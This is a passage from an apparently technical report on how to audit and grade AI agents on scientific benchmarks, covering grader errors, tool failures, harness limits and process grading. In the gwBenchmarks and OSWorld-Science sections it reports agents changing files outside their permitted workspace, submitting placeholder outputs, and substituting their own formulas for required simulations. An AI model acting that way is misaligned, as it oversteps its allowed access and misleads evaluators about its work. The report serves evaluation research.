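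Even with detailed instructions, some good files probably fail. Koch and colleagues compare each file with the published one on up to four measures, multiply the results, and pass files that score at least 0.80. A file that scores 0.92 on each of three measures gets 0.78 overall and fails. To set the cut-off, they asked experts to rate 25 files and averaged the scores of those the experts considered equivalent in meaning to the originals. Unless those files all scored exactly 0.80, some of them must fail. If their scores were spread evenly around the average, about half would fail.

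Formatting errors also affected the ranking. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.41, partly because it formatted some files incorrectly in three tasks. The leader, GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 0.48. If Claude Opus 5 scored zero on those three tasks, its average on the other 17 would be 0.48, equal to the leader's overall score. Koch and colleagues disclose the problem.

### BenchGuard's automated audit

Reviewing every question by hand takes a lot of work, so Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which uses language models to look for faults in benchmarks. A model receives the task's instructions, the reference program, the grading script and a description of the computing environment. It compares them and lists any conflicts, with the relevant lines of code and a confidence estimate. Specialists then decide whether each reported fault is real.

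Tu and colleagues ran BenchGuard on the 102 tasks in ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis that nine specialists had helped to check. It found 12 faults that the benchmark's developers confirmed, seven in the instructions, four in the reference solutions and one in the grading script. One task named the wrong input file, and another could not be completed as written. Not all 12 would cause false failures, since one is contamination of the test data, which could just as well make a task too easy.

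On BixBench-Verified-50, five models together identified 20 of the 24 issues behind Phylo's revisions, while the best single model identified 13. The audit took less than 12 minutes and cost less than $15.

The 83.3 percent figure counts an issue as found if any of the five models reported it, and the models together produced 383 reports on 50 questions. Many reports were duplicates or did not match a known fault, so a specialist would still have a lot to read. A language model decided which reports matched, and several members of the team work at Phylo, whose revisions served as the standard.

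Some of the unmatched reports were real discoveries. In one question, the reference program removed two samples that the instructions never mentioned. All five models reported this, but the human reviewers had missed it. Tu and colleagues suggest that people who know a solution well stop noticing the choices in it. The reviewers also made one revision that was probably unnecessary, requiring a decimal instead of a percentage although the grader accepted both.

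### OmicsBench's graders for equivalent answers

An evaluator can prevent many naming and format failures by changing the grader. For example, the gene CD274 is also called PD-L1 and B7-H1. If the reference answer used one of these names, a grader that compares text would reject the other two.

*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) includes 58 graders for different kinds of biological answer. The graders look up the names of genes, organisms and several other kinds of entity in reference databases, so that any accepted name matches. They also ignore differences that have no biological meaning. For example, one common analysis produces a list of biological processes with a p-value for each. Its grader requires the right processes in any order and compares the p-values on a logarithmic scale, because two correct analyses may give slightly different values.

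Agents still failed often, with 12 models averaging between 0.43 and 0.57 without feedback across 97 tasks with 662 parts. The most common fault was returning far more or far fewer results than requested. Agents also replaced the stated selection rule with their own, such as testing only genes they had chosen beforehand. A language model classified these failures and no human checked its work, so the exact shares are uncertain. But differences in naming clearly do not explain most of the low scores.

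Lenient matching can cause false passes, for example when a gene name refers to more than one gene. An evaluator should therefore test a grader with wrong answers that resemble the right one, as well as with synonyms. A fault in a grader may also have little effect on the result. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, fixed two faults in the grading of a bioinformatics test, and the measured difference between two sets of instructions changed only from 9.4 to 10.0 points.

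### An audit procedure for failures

1. Check the benchmark first. Grade the reference answer, the same answer in other reasonable formats, and any valid alternatives that specialists can name. Then use language models to compare the instructions, reference program and grading script.
2. Draw a random sample of failures from each type of task. If 5 percent of failures are false, a sample of 30 has a 21 percent chance of containing none, and a sample of 60 has a 5 percent chance. To cover rare types of failure, sample them more heavily and give each one less weight in the total, as *DMAIC-Bench* does.
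3. Mix in some passing runs, and remove the grades and the models' names. Otherwise the specialists will know that every run failed and may look for a reason.
4. Give two specialists the task, the trace and the answer, but not the reference value. Each decides independently whether the method is sound. Record the run as disputed if they still disagree after discussion.
5. Show them the reference value. If a sound run failed, identify which of the five reasons applies.
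6. Have someone else recalculate the reference value by a different valid method, starting from the raw data. If the two results differ by more than the tolerance, find out why before grading anyone against either.
7. Correct the task, the reference value or the grader. If only the reference or grader changed, regrade every stored answer from every model, including the passes, because an agent that made the same mistake as the reference will have passed. If the wording changed, run all the models again.
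8. Publish each correction with its reason, the number of questions removed, and the scores on the same questions before and after.

Some failures will remain unclear. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an audit that sorted 150 failed runs into agent failures, grader errors, broken tasks and cases with insufficient evidence. The last category spares reviewers from guessing when a trace is incomplete. Language models can help sort the runs, but specialists should make the final decision, because in DMAIC-Bench three language models agreed only moderately with the experts.

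Hiding the reference value in step 4 matters most when that value may be wrong, because a reviewer who sees it first is likely to treat any difference from it as the agent's mistake. The task's writer should not be one of the two judges, but can help in step 5 by explaining choices that the instructions left out.

### Why an evaluator should not audit only failures

Auditing only the failing runs can raise the score but never lower it, even if every correction is right, because some failures may become passes while false passes go unchecked.

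In the earlier example with *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20, the weaker agent does 10 sound runs out of 100 and scores 17 percent. Correcting its 2 false fails raises the score to 19 percent, further from the true value of 10 percent. The stronger agent does 60 sound runs and scores 52 percent. Correcting its 12 false fails raises the score to 64 percent, which is 4 points too high instead of 8 points too low.

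In general, a perfect audit of failures adds back the *bs* that false fails had removed:

*m* + *bs* = *s* + *a*(1 − *s*)

The remaining error, *a*(1 − *s*), is never negative, and for a given *a* it is largest for the weakest models. An evaluator with time to read 60 traces should therefore read some passes and some failures, then use both results to correct the score.

The same problem arises when an evaluator examines only one model's failures. The evaluator will find the valid alternatives that this model used but may miss those that other models used. If only the runs that were read can gain credit, the audited model gets an advantage. Sampling failures from every model reduces this bias, and doing so matters most when the evaluator also makes one of the agents.

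## Separating gaps in scientific knowledge from faulty tool use

A grader can correctly fail a run even when the model had the scientific knowledge the task required. The agent may have mishandled the software, or its harness may have stopped it from finishing. In Crucible, for example, GLM-5.3 lost all credit for its synthesis routes because of a misplaced bracket.

Failures caused by tool errors are often easier to fix than gaps in knowledge. A better tool or a small repair to the harness can turn them into passes without changing the model. An evaluator who mistakes them for missing knowledge may badly underestimate what the same model could do a few months later.

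### The same science with and without code

One way to separate knowledge gaps from faulty tool use is to test the same science with and without code. For the lithium task in which agents subtracted the wrong atoms' motion, evaluators could ask a model which atoms' average motion to subtract and why, and separately ask it to write the LAMMPS script. A model that passes only the first test has the physics right but can't put it into practice.

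*Same Biology, Different Scores* introduces DISSECT, a benchmark of nine agentic biosecurity tasks that includes two matched pairs of this kind, spanning molecular biology and biosecurity reasoning. Some frontier models scored near the ceiling without code and near the floor with it. Model rankings could also flip, so a model that looks better at biology may only be better at running code.

Some models also refused a task when they had a tool interface but answered it without one. A grader that marks refusals as wrong would count these refusals as failures of tool use. On tasks that mainly required reasoning, code tools sometimes lowered performance. This is probably not the usual effect of tools, since *SciAgentGym* (2026), which has 259 tasks and 1,780 scientific tools, found that agents with tools outperformed models that only reasoned. Long sequences of tool use were still a separate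 difficulty.

Two pairs are enough to show that the problem exists but not how common it is, and *Same Biology, Different Scores* calls its evidence preliminary. Matched tasks can also differ in more than the need for code. The version with code may involve more data or a strict file format, while the version without code may hint at the method by naming the quantity that matters. Either difference would make the tool problem look larger than it is.

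### Knowledge questions and full simulations in MDGYM

Kumar and colleagues made a larger comparison of knowledge and performance. They ran four models in three general-purpose agent harnesses on MDGYM's 200 molecular simulation problems. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenHands harness, solved 69 percent of the easy problems and 30 percent each of the medium and hard ones. The same four models answered 160 multiple-choice questions based on the problems and a separate set called MD-QA.

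| Model | MDGYM knowledge questions | MD-QA | Mean simulation score | Share of failures that came from error-free runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 90% | 0.49 | 22% |
| GPT 5.5 | 90% | 95% | 0.44 | 38% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88% | 97.5% | 0.27 | 6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 80% | 88.75% | 0.06 | 1% |

The knowledge scores are poor predictors of the simulation scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro did best on MD-QA but came third on the simulations, and Qwen 3.8 27B answered 80 percent of the knowledge questions while solving almost no simulations.

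Kumar and colleagues conclude that the models know the individual commands and concepts but fail to combine them. That is plausible, but the gap between 90 percent and 30 percent doesn't prove it. Multiple-choice questions let a model recognize an answer it could not have produced. Small gaps in knowledge also add up over a long task. If a simulation depends on ten independent decisions and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, it will get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time, even if it never mistypes a command.

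A second experiment by Kumar and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They supplied agents with the correct simulation output for 50 problems and asked them only to calculate the requested quantities from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved 72 percent. When the agents also had to run the simulations, Claude solved 20 percent of the same problems and DeepSeek solved 44 percent.

The two models were therefore equally good at the analysis, and the difference between them came from running the simulation. If success at the analysis doesn't depend on whether the model ran the simulation itself, Sonnet 4.6 produced usable output for about 28 percent of the problems (0.20/0.72) and DeepSeek V4 Pro for about 61 percent (0.44/0.72). Both failed 28 percent of the problems even when given perfect data, so better simulation tools alone would not have brought them to 100 percent.

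These figures are rough. With 50 problems, a measured rate of 72 percent is compatible with a true rate of about 58 to 83 percent. The 50 problems were probably easier than the rest, because DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better on them than on the whole benchmark. Neither Sonnet 4.6 nor DeepSeek V4 Pro was among the strongest models in the study, and stronger models might produce different results.

The last column of the table covers runs in which the software reported no error but the answer was wrong. These runs make up a larger share of failures for the two strongest models. They also make up a larger share of all runs, at least 11 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and at least 21 percent for GPT 5.5, compared with at most 6 percent and 1 percent for the other two models. The difference is therefore not just a result of the stronger models failing less often. The weaker models usually failed earlier,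 for example by stopping before the simulation was complete.

Faulty tool use is hard to distinguish from a gap in knowledge when the error is silent. An agent that uses the wrong spin state for oxygen may not know the right one, or may know it and forget to change the default. The evaluator can ask the same model which spin state to use, in a new session without tools. A correct answer suggests that the model had the knowledge but did not apply it. Specialists may still call that a failure of scientific judgment, since checking whether a result makes physical sense is part of doing science.

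### Replaying failed runs with one change

Correcting one thing in a failed run and running it again can also show how close it came to succeeding. *OSWorld-Science* did this for 14 tasks in OpenFOAM, a program that simulates fluid flow. Each agent had to solve the same problem on a coarse grid and a fine grid and deliver both solutions as tables. Twelve models attempted each task once, and 91 of the 168 runs failed. Where the cause was in doubt, the researchers re-ran the agent's files, unchanged or with a single change, and graded the results the same way.

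| Cause of failure | Failed runs | Full credit after one change |
|---|---|---|
| The solver never began calculating on at least one grid | 49 | Not reported |
| The agent submitted its own formula or program's results in place of the simulation | 4 | Not reported |
| A setting contradicted the instructions | 20 | 8 |
| The setup was correct, but the calculation was unfinished or the results were lost on export | 18 | 12 |

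In the last group, the only change was to let the calculation finish, run the export program, or print the results with more digits. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol solved a turbulent flow correctly but scored 0.125 because it exported its results with 6 digits when the task required at least 8. GPT-5.6 Terra had reached the same solution and made the same mistake. When the researchers replayed Terra's run, the results scored 0.125 with 6 digits and 1 with 12.

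The eight runs with a wrong setting are weaker evidence of hidden ability. Kimi K3 chose a numerical method that the instructions explicitly excluded, and replacing one word in its settings file earned full credit. But whoever made the correction knew which word was wrong, and the agent didn't. It had displayed the file six times in its last 24 steps, though the relevant line was visible in only two of those views, and it never questioned the setting. In most of the 20 runs with a wrong setting, though, the agent described the physics correctly and then typed something different.

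The replays would raise the overall pass rate only modestly. The agents passed 77 of the 168 runs, or 46 percent. Counting the 12 runs with a correct setup as passes would bring this to 53 percent, and counting the other eight as well would bring it to 58 percent. In more than half of the failures, the agent never got the solver running on both grids.

### Limits set by the harness

Some obstacles have little to do with either science or scientific software. In *OSWorld-Science*, agents see screenshots and control the mouse by giving coordinates, and four models often gave them on the wrong scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, tried to click an option 1,113 pixels across and 408 down, but clicked at 580 and 377, which would have been correct on a screen 1,000 units wide and 1,000 high.

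These four models failed all 56 of their runs in Ansys Fluent, another fluid-flow program, and misplaced clicks were the main cause of 39 of those failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 6 of 14 tasks in OpenFOAM, which agents can run by typing commands. An evaluator who had tested the model only in Fluent would have concluded that it could not simulate fluids. A harness that rescaled the clicks would remove this obstacle, although no one has measured how many of the 39 runs would then pass.

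Agents also lost credit because of limits on time and memory, but these failures were partly their own fault. The harness allowed 100 steps for most tasks and counted each two-second wait as one step. Claude Opus 5 spent 85 steps waiting for one large OpenFOAM calculation, which finished 26 seconds before the run ended and left no time to export the results. Most agents that succeeded on such large problems split the calculation across several processors. Opus 5 had written the file for doing this but never used it.

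The harness also showed each agent only its last five screenshots. In one Fluent task, GPT-6 Astra finished the setup by step 54 and spent the remaining 46 steps rechecking it without starting the calculation. In a separate test on 23 tasks with pathology images, increasing the history from five screenshots to ten raised Opus 5's mean score from 44 to 57 percent. The difference was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it is large enough to be worth testing again.

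An obstacle outside the science can make a task's scores almost uninformative. In one chemistry task, the agent had to interpret a spectrum of a known molecule in a program called Mnova, but first had to install the program and get through its license dialogs. Seven of the 12 models never opened the spectrum and scored zero. Opus 5 wrote an answer from memory before it had installed the program. That answer would have scored 0.70, and the one it submitted after reading the spectrum scored 0.75. The zeros are therefore weak evidence about those seven models' chemistry, and Opus 5 could have earned most of its score without using the data.

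Harnesses seem to matter less for molecular simulation. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the choice of model explained 16.4 percent of the variation in scores and the choice of harness only 0.14 percent. The harness still made a large difference in some cases. GPT 5.5, for example, solved 67 percent of the easy problems in Claude Code and 45 percent in OpenHands. All three harnesses were general-purpose command-line tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much a harness built for simulation would help.

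### A procedure for finding the cause

1. Count refusals and harness failures separately from wrong answers. If a model refuses 40 of 100 runs and passes 30 of the other 60, it passes 30 percent of all runs and 50 percent of those it attempted. The second figure equals its unrestricted pass rate only if it would have done equally well on the tasks it refused. If it would have passed all of them, the rate would be 70 percent. Some refusals are hard to recognize. In *OSWorld-Science*, three runs ended after empty replies or timeouts whose cause is unknown, and these may have been refusals.
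2. Where the purpose is to measure risk, repeat the test with fewer safeguards if the developer allows it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The model did very well on knowledge tests, while its results on agentic tasks were strong but less conclusive. Switching off a filter doesn't stop a model from refusing on its own, so evaluators still need to count refusals.
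3. Write a version of each important task that needs no code but tests the same decisions. Ask for a written answer instead of offering options, and have a specialist check that the wording doesn't give away the method. Run both versions with and without the tool interface, because the interface itself can trigger refusals.
4. Supply correct intermediate results, starting with the last stage and working backward. Give the agent the finished simulation output first, then only a correct input file, then only the problem. The stage at which the pass rate falls most is the main obstacle. The reverse test is also cheap: apply the expert's analysis program to the agent's own simulation output. If this gives the reference value, the agent's mistake was in the analysis.
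5. Replay a random sample of failures with one change each. First re-run them unchanged to confirm that they fail again. Record whether the change only required more time or a different format, or whether someone had to know the science to choose it. Stick to one change, because enough corrections will make any run pass.
6. Test the model in a second harness, several times in each. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Long-Horizon Single-Cell Biology*, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 16 of 63 attempts in one harness and 13 of 63 in another, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 had the same total in both of its harnesses but solved different tasks. Repeated runs show whether a task is out of reach in one harness or the model was just unlucky.
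7. Report the results separately. Cribbs points out that writing a workflow with specified tools, choosing the tools, recovering from a damaged file and interpreting the results are different skills. A model can be excellent at one and dangerously poor at another, and an average hides this.

The last step also prevents misusing the other results. The score with supplied output and the score after replays measure how an agent performs with help, so neither should replace the original score.

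### Whether a tool failure is a lasting limit

The tool failures in a study of virus databases can be read in two opposite ways. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026) describes VirBench, a test in which agents retrieve sets of genetic sequences that match 120 detailed requests. Public-health researchers need such sets to track outbreaks and check that diagnostic tests still work. Six systems attempted the requests using whatever access they could find, and their mean accuracy ranged from 16.9 to 91.3 percent.

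On the first reading, faulty tool use is a real limit. Claude Sonnet 4 received the same request for Ebola sequences three times and returned 106, 15 and 5 records, when the correct number was 266. The set of 106 looked plausible but contained no sequences from Guinea, and using it moved the estimated origin of the 2014 outbreak from January to April. Someone without training in the field would probably not have noticed the error, so the model's knowledge of virology would have been of little use to them.

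On the second reading, the limit is temporary. Luebbert's team built a program that handles the database's filters reliably and gave it to the same agents. All of them then scored above 90 percent, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.7 percent. The weakest system gained more than 70 points without any change to the model. GPT-5.5 had found the program on its own in one of its 360 earlier runs, the only time it answered that request correctly.

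The program does most of the difficult work, so the higher scores measure the agent and the program together. This is still the relevant measure if anyone who might use the agent can also use the program. Luebbert expects that models may soon manage without such help, which would make the distinction less important.

*OSWorld-Science* offers some support for that expectation. Claude Fable 5.1 passed all 14 OpenFOAM tasks and all 14 Fluent tasks with the same screenshots and short history that had hampered other models. The harness made the tasks harder, but a stronger model could still pass them without a better harness.

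Silent scientific errors may last longer than failures of format, time and access. A harness that corrects syntax or rescales clicks will not detect that an agent's force field is unsuitable. Kumar and colleagues suggest adding programs that check whether results are physically reasonable, but they did not test this. Until someone does, it seems safer to treat failures of format, time and access as likely to disappear soon, and to make no firm prediction about failures in which the software ran normally but the physics was wrong.

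An evaluator should therefore state what a score is meant to estimate. If the harness is like the one people use, the original score is the best estimate of what the agent can do today without expert help. The score with the best tools already available is a better guide to what the model could do over the next year. An expert who can spot and correct a wrong setting may get more from the model than either score suggests.

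## Grading the workflow as well as the answer

Audits happen after a benchmark has run and usually cover only a sample of the runs. With process grading, an evaluator builds checks on the workflow into the grader, so every run has to meet them. This reduces false passes, but a badly chosen check will reject good work that the evaluator did not foresee.

### The options from light to heavy

The simplest option is to ask for intermediate values along with the answer. In the comparison of butane and isobutane, the wrong spin state for oxygen cancels out of the final difference, but it would be obvious in the energy of a single oxygen molecule. However, asking for intermediate values can give away the method. An agent that has to report oxygen's spin state will probably stop to think about it. Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*,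 considered grading the intermediate steps of an analysis but decided against it, because naming the steps could reveal the intended path or push agents toward it.

A program can also check the output files to see whether the simulation finished, used the right units and covered every requested case. Rawat and Flek did something similar when they read CAMB's settings from the agent's code. Such checks cost almost nothing per run, but they work only if the files have the expected format.

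Replaying the submitted code takes more computing time, but it shows that the code produced the answer. In *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, Pham and Hy (2026) place replayable computation third on a five-stage scale, after illustrative outputs and completed runs and before scientifically evaluated computations and experimentally tested predictions. They reviewed 109 systems and found that planning and tool use had advanced faster than replayability.

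Invariants are relations that any correct result must satisfy, however the agent obtained it. For example, energy must balance, a finer grid must barely change the answer, and a simple limiting case must give its known result. In a statistical analysis, a real difference between treated and untreated samples should disappear if someone randomly shuffles their labels. Eulig's regime-shift check applies a similar idea to an agent's explanation.

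A wrong program can still satisfy some invariants. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had agents write finite element programs, which calculate how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. They examined 249 wrong submissions from agents that could run their own tests before submitting. In 70 percent of these, the agent had relied on general consistency checks. GLM-5.2, for example, took the symmetry of a matrix and correct behavior on a perfect cube as confirmation that its program was right, but the program failed on distorted pieces. Because the sample contained only failures, the 70 percent figure does not show how often such checks work. In another run, a program matched an exact solution to about eleven decimal places. A separate testing agent then shifted every point on the boundary by the same amount and found that an interior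 point moved incorrectly, which exposed a wrong derivative.

The option that takes the most work is a rubric, a list of criteria that an expert writes for each task. Specialists can apply it themselves, but evaluators often have a language model grade the outputs or the trace. *SciWorkBench* grades this way and hides which agent did the work. It argues that rubrics suit tasks with several valid solutions better than exact matching does, but this is true only if the rubric's author allowed for those solutions.

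### Clean replay and rubric grading in PaperBenchX

Wu, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperBenchX*, combine replay, automatic checks and a rubric. Each of their 93 tasks asks an agent to reproduce a key result from a published paper, in fields from antenna design to computational chemistry. The agent gets the paper, a description of the required outputs and the specialist software, but not the rubric. Grading has four steps:

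1. The agent submits a package in which one script runs the whole workflow. The evaluator deletes all earlier results, rebuilds the computing environment, disconnects it from the internet and runs the script.
2. The evaluator freezes the new output files. Only these count as evidence. The agent's report can point to a file but cannot replace one.
3. Programs check everything they can test directly, such as units, file formats and numerical tolerances.
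4. GPT-5.6 Sol judges the remaining criteria, using the hidden rubric and an expert's own outputs.

A typical task has 38 criteria, which cover how the agent modeled the problem, whether the simulation ran properly and whether the results support the paper's claim. If a file is missing, the agent loses credit only on the criteria that depend on it. The task counts as fully reproduced if the weighted score exceeds 90 percent.

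Much of the protection against false fails comes from the preparation. For each task, an expert decides in advance which alternative methods are acceptable. The expert also grades successful, partly successful and invalid workflows to confirm that the rubric separates them, and two other experts review the result. This takes about ten hours per task.

The ten agent configurations averaged 63 percent on modeling, 62 percent on execution and 43 percent on validation. The best, GPT-6 Astra, fully reproduced 13 of the 93 papers. On a task about coupling light into an optical chip, it earned full credit for execution but only 42 percent for validation. An evaluator who checked only that the simulations had run would have passed it.

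Under the 90 percent rule, if 38 criteria carry equal weight, a run can miss three and still count as a full reproduction, even if one of the three invalidates the result. Making the essential criteria compulsory would be safer. GPT-5.6 Sol was both a grader and one of the models tested, so it graded its own submissions.

### Three separate judgments in gwBenchmarks

*gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026) excludes the workflow from its score. Its eight tasks concern gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. In most tasks, the agent builds a model that predicts some property of the waves or the black holes.

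The evaluators first check integrity, meaning whether the submission follows the rules and whether the agent's records support its claims. They look for placeholder outputs, prohibited methods and models that don't cover all the test cases. They then measure the outcome with fixed programs, stored where the agent cannot change them, and ignore the agent's self-reported score. Finally, for diagnosis, they use fixed scripts to search the saved code, reports and change logs for signs of trouble, such as a test on too few cases, but the findings do not alter the score.

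An integrity check excluded two of the 15 agent configurations before scoring. Gemini 2.5 Pro had changed files outside its permitted workspace, and Hy3 Preview had submitted placeholders. The check also changed the ranking on a task that required an explicit formula for a waveform. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest error, 0.018, but its model used a prohibited learned representation, so the best valid entry was Claude Opus 4.7's, with an error of 0.042.

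Separate judgments also distinguish a poor check from a poor model, which a single combined grade would hide. On a different waveform task, Opus 4.7 tested its model on only 20 samples, so Islam and colleagues rejected the performance Opus claimed. But the model was complete, so they scored it on the full set as usual.

The diagnostic findings would have been an unreliable basis for a score. Opus 5's scripts reported 34 problems with evaluation and 10 with physics, while GPT-5.6 Sol's reported 78 and 1. The two sets of scripts searched for different things, so the counts do not measure disagreement about the same question, but they do show how much a process score can depend on who writes the checks.

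### Ignored evidence in the Corral study

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, argue that outcome scores cannot show whether an agent reasons well. Using the Corral test framework, they ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown ions in a solution. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all much weaker than today's best models.

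The reasoning analysis covers about 620 traces in which the agents wrote out their thinking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step, for example as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence or judgment. It then linked steps, such as from a piece of evidence to the judgment it informed. Ríos-García and colleagues searched the resulting diagrams for patterns of good and bad reasoning.

In 68 percent of the traces, the agent collected at least one piece of evidence that it never used. In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26 percent. In one run, Sonnet 4.5 compared a candidate molecule's simulated spectrum with the measured one, wrote that the mismatch ruled the molecule out, and then submitted that molecule as its answer.

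Unused evidence was most common, at 82 percent, in tasks with a well-defined procedure, including some on which the best agents scored close to the maximum. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that when an agent ignores contrary evidence, a right answer gives no assurance about the next problem, and that evaluators who look only at answers will never notice the ignored evidence. Kevin Jablonka, a co-author, told Science News that a scientific result usually deserves trust only if the process behind it does (*AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*).

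The coding rules probably inflate the 82 percent figure. Claude had to label every tool output as evidence, and it could link evidence to a hypothesis or a judgment but not directly to the next action. An agent that fetched a crystal structure and passed it straight to the simulator without writing a comment could therefore count as ignoring evidence. Claude was also told to leave out any link it was unsure of. Experts agreed with 95.7 percent of its labels and links in a sample of 25 traces, but this mainly tests the links Claude drew, not the ones it missed.

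Another reason for caution is that failing every run with unused evidence would have penalized the best model most. Unused evidence appeared in 81 percent of traces from Sonnet 4.5, the best performer, and in 35 percent of those from GPT-OSS-120B.

The 68 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents reason badly, although individual cases such as the rejected molecule are clear. Evaluators can also detect unreliable work from outcome scores if they repeat each task. In two of the domains that required agents to form and test hypotheses, the chance that every attempt succeeded fell below 5 percent within four to six attempts. A better test of the argument would be to split the runs with correct answers into those that ignored evidence and those that didn't, then try both groups' methods on new versions of the same tasks.

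### The case against process grading

A rubric based on one expert's method can penalize sound work that takes another route. In one gwBenchmarks task, six agents had to find the frequencies at which a spinning black hole vibrates after a collision. Five fitted smooth curves to the frequencies as a function of the spin, χ. GPT-5.2 first replaced the spin with √(1 − χ²), which makes the frequencies vary more gently where the spin is close to its maximum. All six met the required accuracy of one part in a million. A rubric that required fitting against χ would have failed GPT-5.2 for a choice physicists would recognize as sensible.

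Agents can also meet a procedural requirement without benefiting from it. Islam and colleagues told agents to try at least 20 modeling approaches. Of the 87 score sheets that agents kept, 32 ended at exactly 20 approaches. Later approaches were typically no better than earlier ones, so giving credit for the number of approaches would have measured how well agents followed the instruction.

Judges also make errors. In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) used four language models to grade 1,068 attempts at single-cell data analysis against rubrics. The judges agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.90. However, a run with a correct final answer received a higher rubric score than a run with a wrong one only 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure was 79 percent in the companion study of spatial biology. Some of this mismatch is legitimate,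 because an agent can do most of an analysis well and still draw the wrong conclusion, and the answer key rejects some valid claims. But the rubric scores also varied with the style of the model that did the work, so Diks and colleagues use them only for diagnosis.

Judges may disagree on harder questions. Hamdi and colleagues asked three language models to label what was wrong with the agents' self-checks, and all three chose the same set of labels in only 104 of the 249 cases. Requiring identical sets is a strict standard, since each judge could choose several labels, but any one judge would still often have given a different verdict from the others.

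The trace may not show how the agent reached its answer. In Science News, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares the problem to that of a fitness trainer on the phone, who hears grunts and a report of ten crunches but cannot know whether anyone did them. Models trained on nonsensical reasoning steps can still give right answers. This objection is serious for a grader that scores written reasoning, but less serious for one that reads the input file, because the file records which force field the simulation used, whatever the agent wrote.

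Grading the workflow takes specialist time, which limits the number of runs that can be graded. If a specialist has time to read 60 traces, a pass rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 13 points. An automatic grader that checks 1,000 answers has a margin of about 3 points, so its score may be closer to the true rate even if it is biased by a few points. The workflow also may not matter, for instance when the product is dangerous however the agent made it.

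### How a process requirement changes the error rates

Suppose a grader has the familiar error rates, *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.20. The evaluator adds a judge that approves 90 percent of sound workflows and 30 percent of unsound ones. A run now passes only if its answer is within the tolerance and the judge approves its workflow. If the judge's errors do not depend on whether the answer was accepted, the new rates are:

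*a* = 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03

*b* = 1 − (0.80 × 0.90) = 0.28

| | Answer only | Answer and workflow |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate, *a* | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| False-fail rate, *b* | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Score of an agent with 10% sound runs | 17% | 9.9% |
| Score of an agent with 60% sound runs | 52% | 44.4% |
| Slope, 1 − *a* − *b* | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The weaker agent's score is now almost exactly right, while the stronger agent's score is nearly 16 points too low instead of 8. The slope has barely changed, so the grader separates the two agents no better than before.

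The requirement improves the slope only if it lowers *a* by more than it raises *b*. Here it lowers *a* by 0.07 and raises *b* by 0.08, so the slope falls by 0.01. If a loose tolerance had made *a* equal to 0.30, the same judge would have lowered it to 0.09, and the slope would have risen from 0.50 to 0.63. A process requirement is therefore most useful on tasks where an unsound run can easily reach an acceptable answer.

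An evaluator might instead pass a run if either its answer is acceptable or the judge accepts its workflow. This would cut *b* to 0.02 but raise *a* to 0.37, because the judge would also accept many unsound runs whose answers failed.

### Checks that any valid method must satisfy

One compromise is to require only what every valid method must satisfy and let the agent choose the steps. A public task in *PaperBenchX* shows how this could work. The agent simulates light striking a stack of six transparent layers cut by narrow air slots. At certain wavelengths, the slots steer light sideways into the layers, where it lingers before escaping, and the reflection changes sharply. The agent has to find these resonances for several slot widths.

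The published task requires a particular simulator and particular kinds of evidence. In a more neutral version, the agent could use any method, but would submit a program that accepts a slot width, a slot spacing and an accuracy setting. The program would return the reflected and transmitted light at each wavelength, along with the resonances. For light that arrives straight on, the evaluator could then run five checks:

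1. **Answer.** The resonances must match the reference values within the tolerance, for the requested slot widths and for one that the agent has not seen.
2. **Energy.** The layers absorb no light, so the reflected and transmitted light must add up to 100 percent of the incoming light, within about 1 point. A simulation that stops before the light has escaped will usually fail.
3. **Convergence.** At a stricter accuracy setting, each resonance must move by less than a fifth of the tolerance. The agent decides what the setting controls, such as the fineness of a grid or the number of terms in a series.
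4. **No slots.** With a slot width of zero, the stack consists of plain layers, whose reflection follows from a textbook formula. A wrong layer thickness or material will show here.
5. **Very close slots.** When the slots are much closer together than the wavelength, each layer behaves like a uniform material with averaged properties, so the textbook formula applies again.

The last check catches an error that three of the others miss. Suppose the agent gave the light the wrong polarization, which is the direction of its electric field. The energy would still balance and the calculation would still converge. The check without slots would also pass, because plain layers reflect both polarizations equally when light arrives straight on. With very close slots, the reflection depends on the polarization because the layer's average permittivity, a measure of how strongly it responds to an electric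 field, depends on the field's direction. If a layer has a permittivity of 4 and air slots replace a tenth of it, the average is 3.7 for a field along the slots and about 3.1 for a field across them. The program would therefore fail the last check.

None of these checks depends on what the agent wrote in its trace, or on whether it ran similar checks itself. The evaluator should still test them before use, on sound programs that use at least two different methods and on programs with planted mistakes. Hamdi and colleagues apply this standard to tests written by language models, counting them as successful only if they accept the correct program and reject the known faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra's tests succeeded 83 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5.1 was best at writing the programs in a single attempt, but its tests succeeded only 50 percent of the time. A specialist should therefore review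 any checks that a model proposes.

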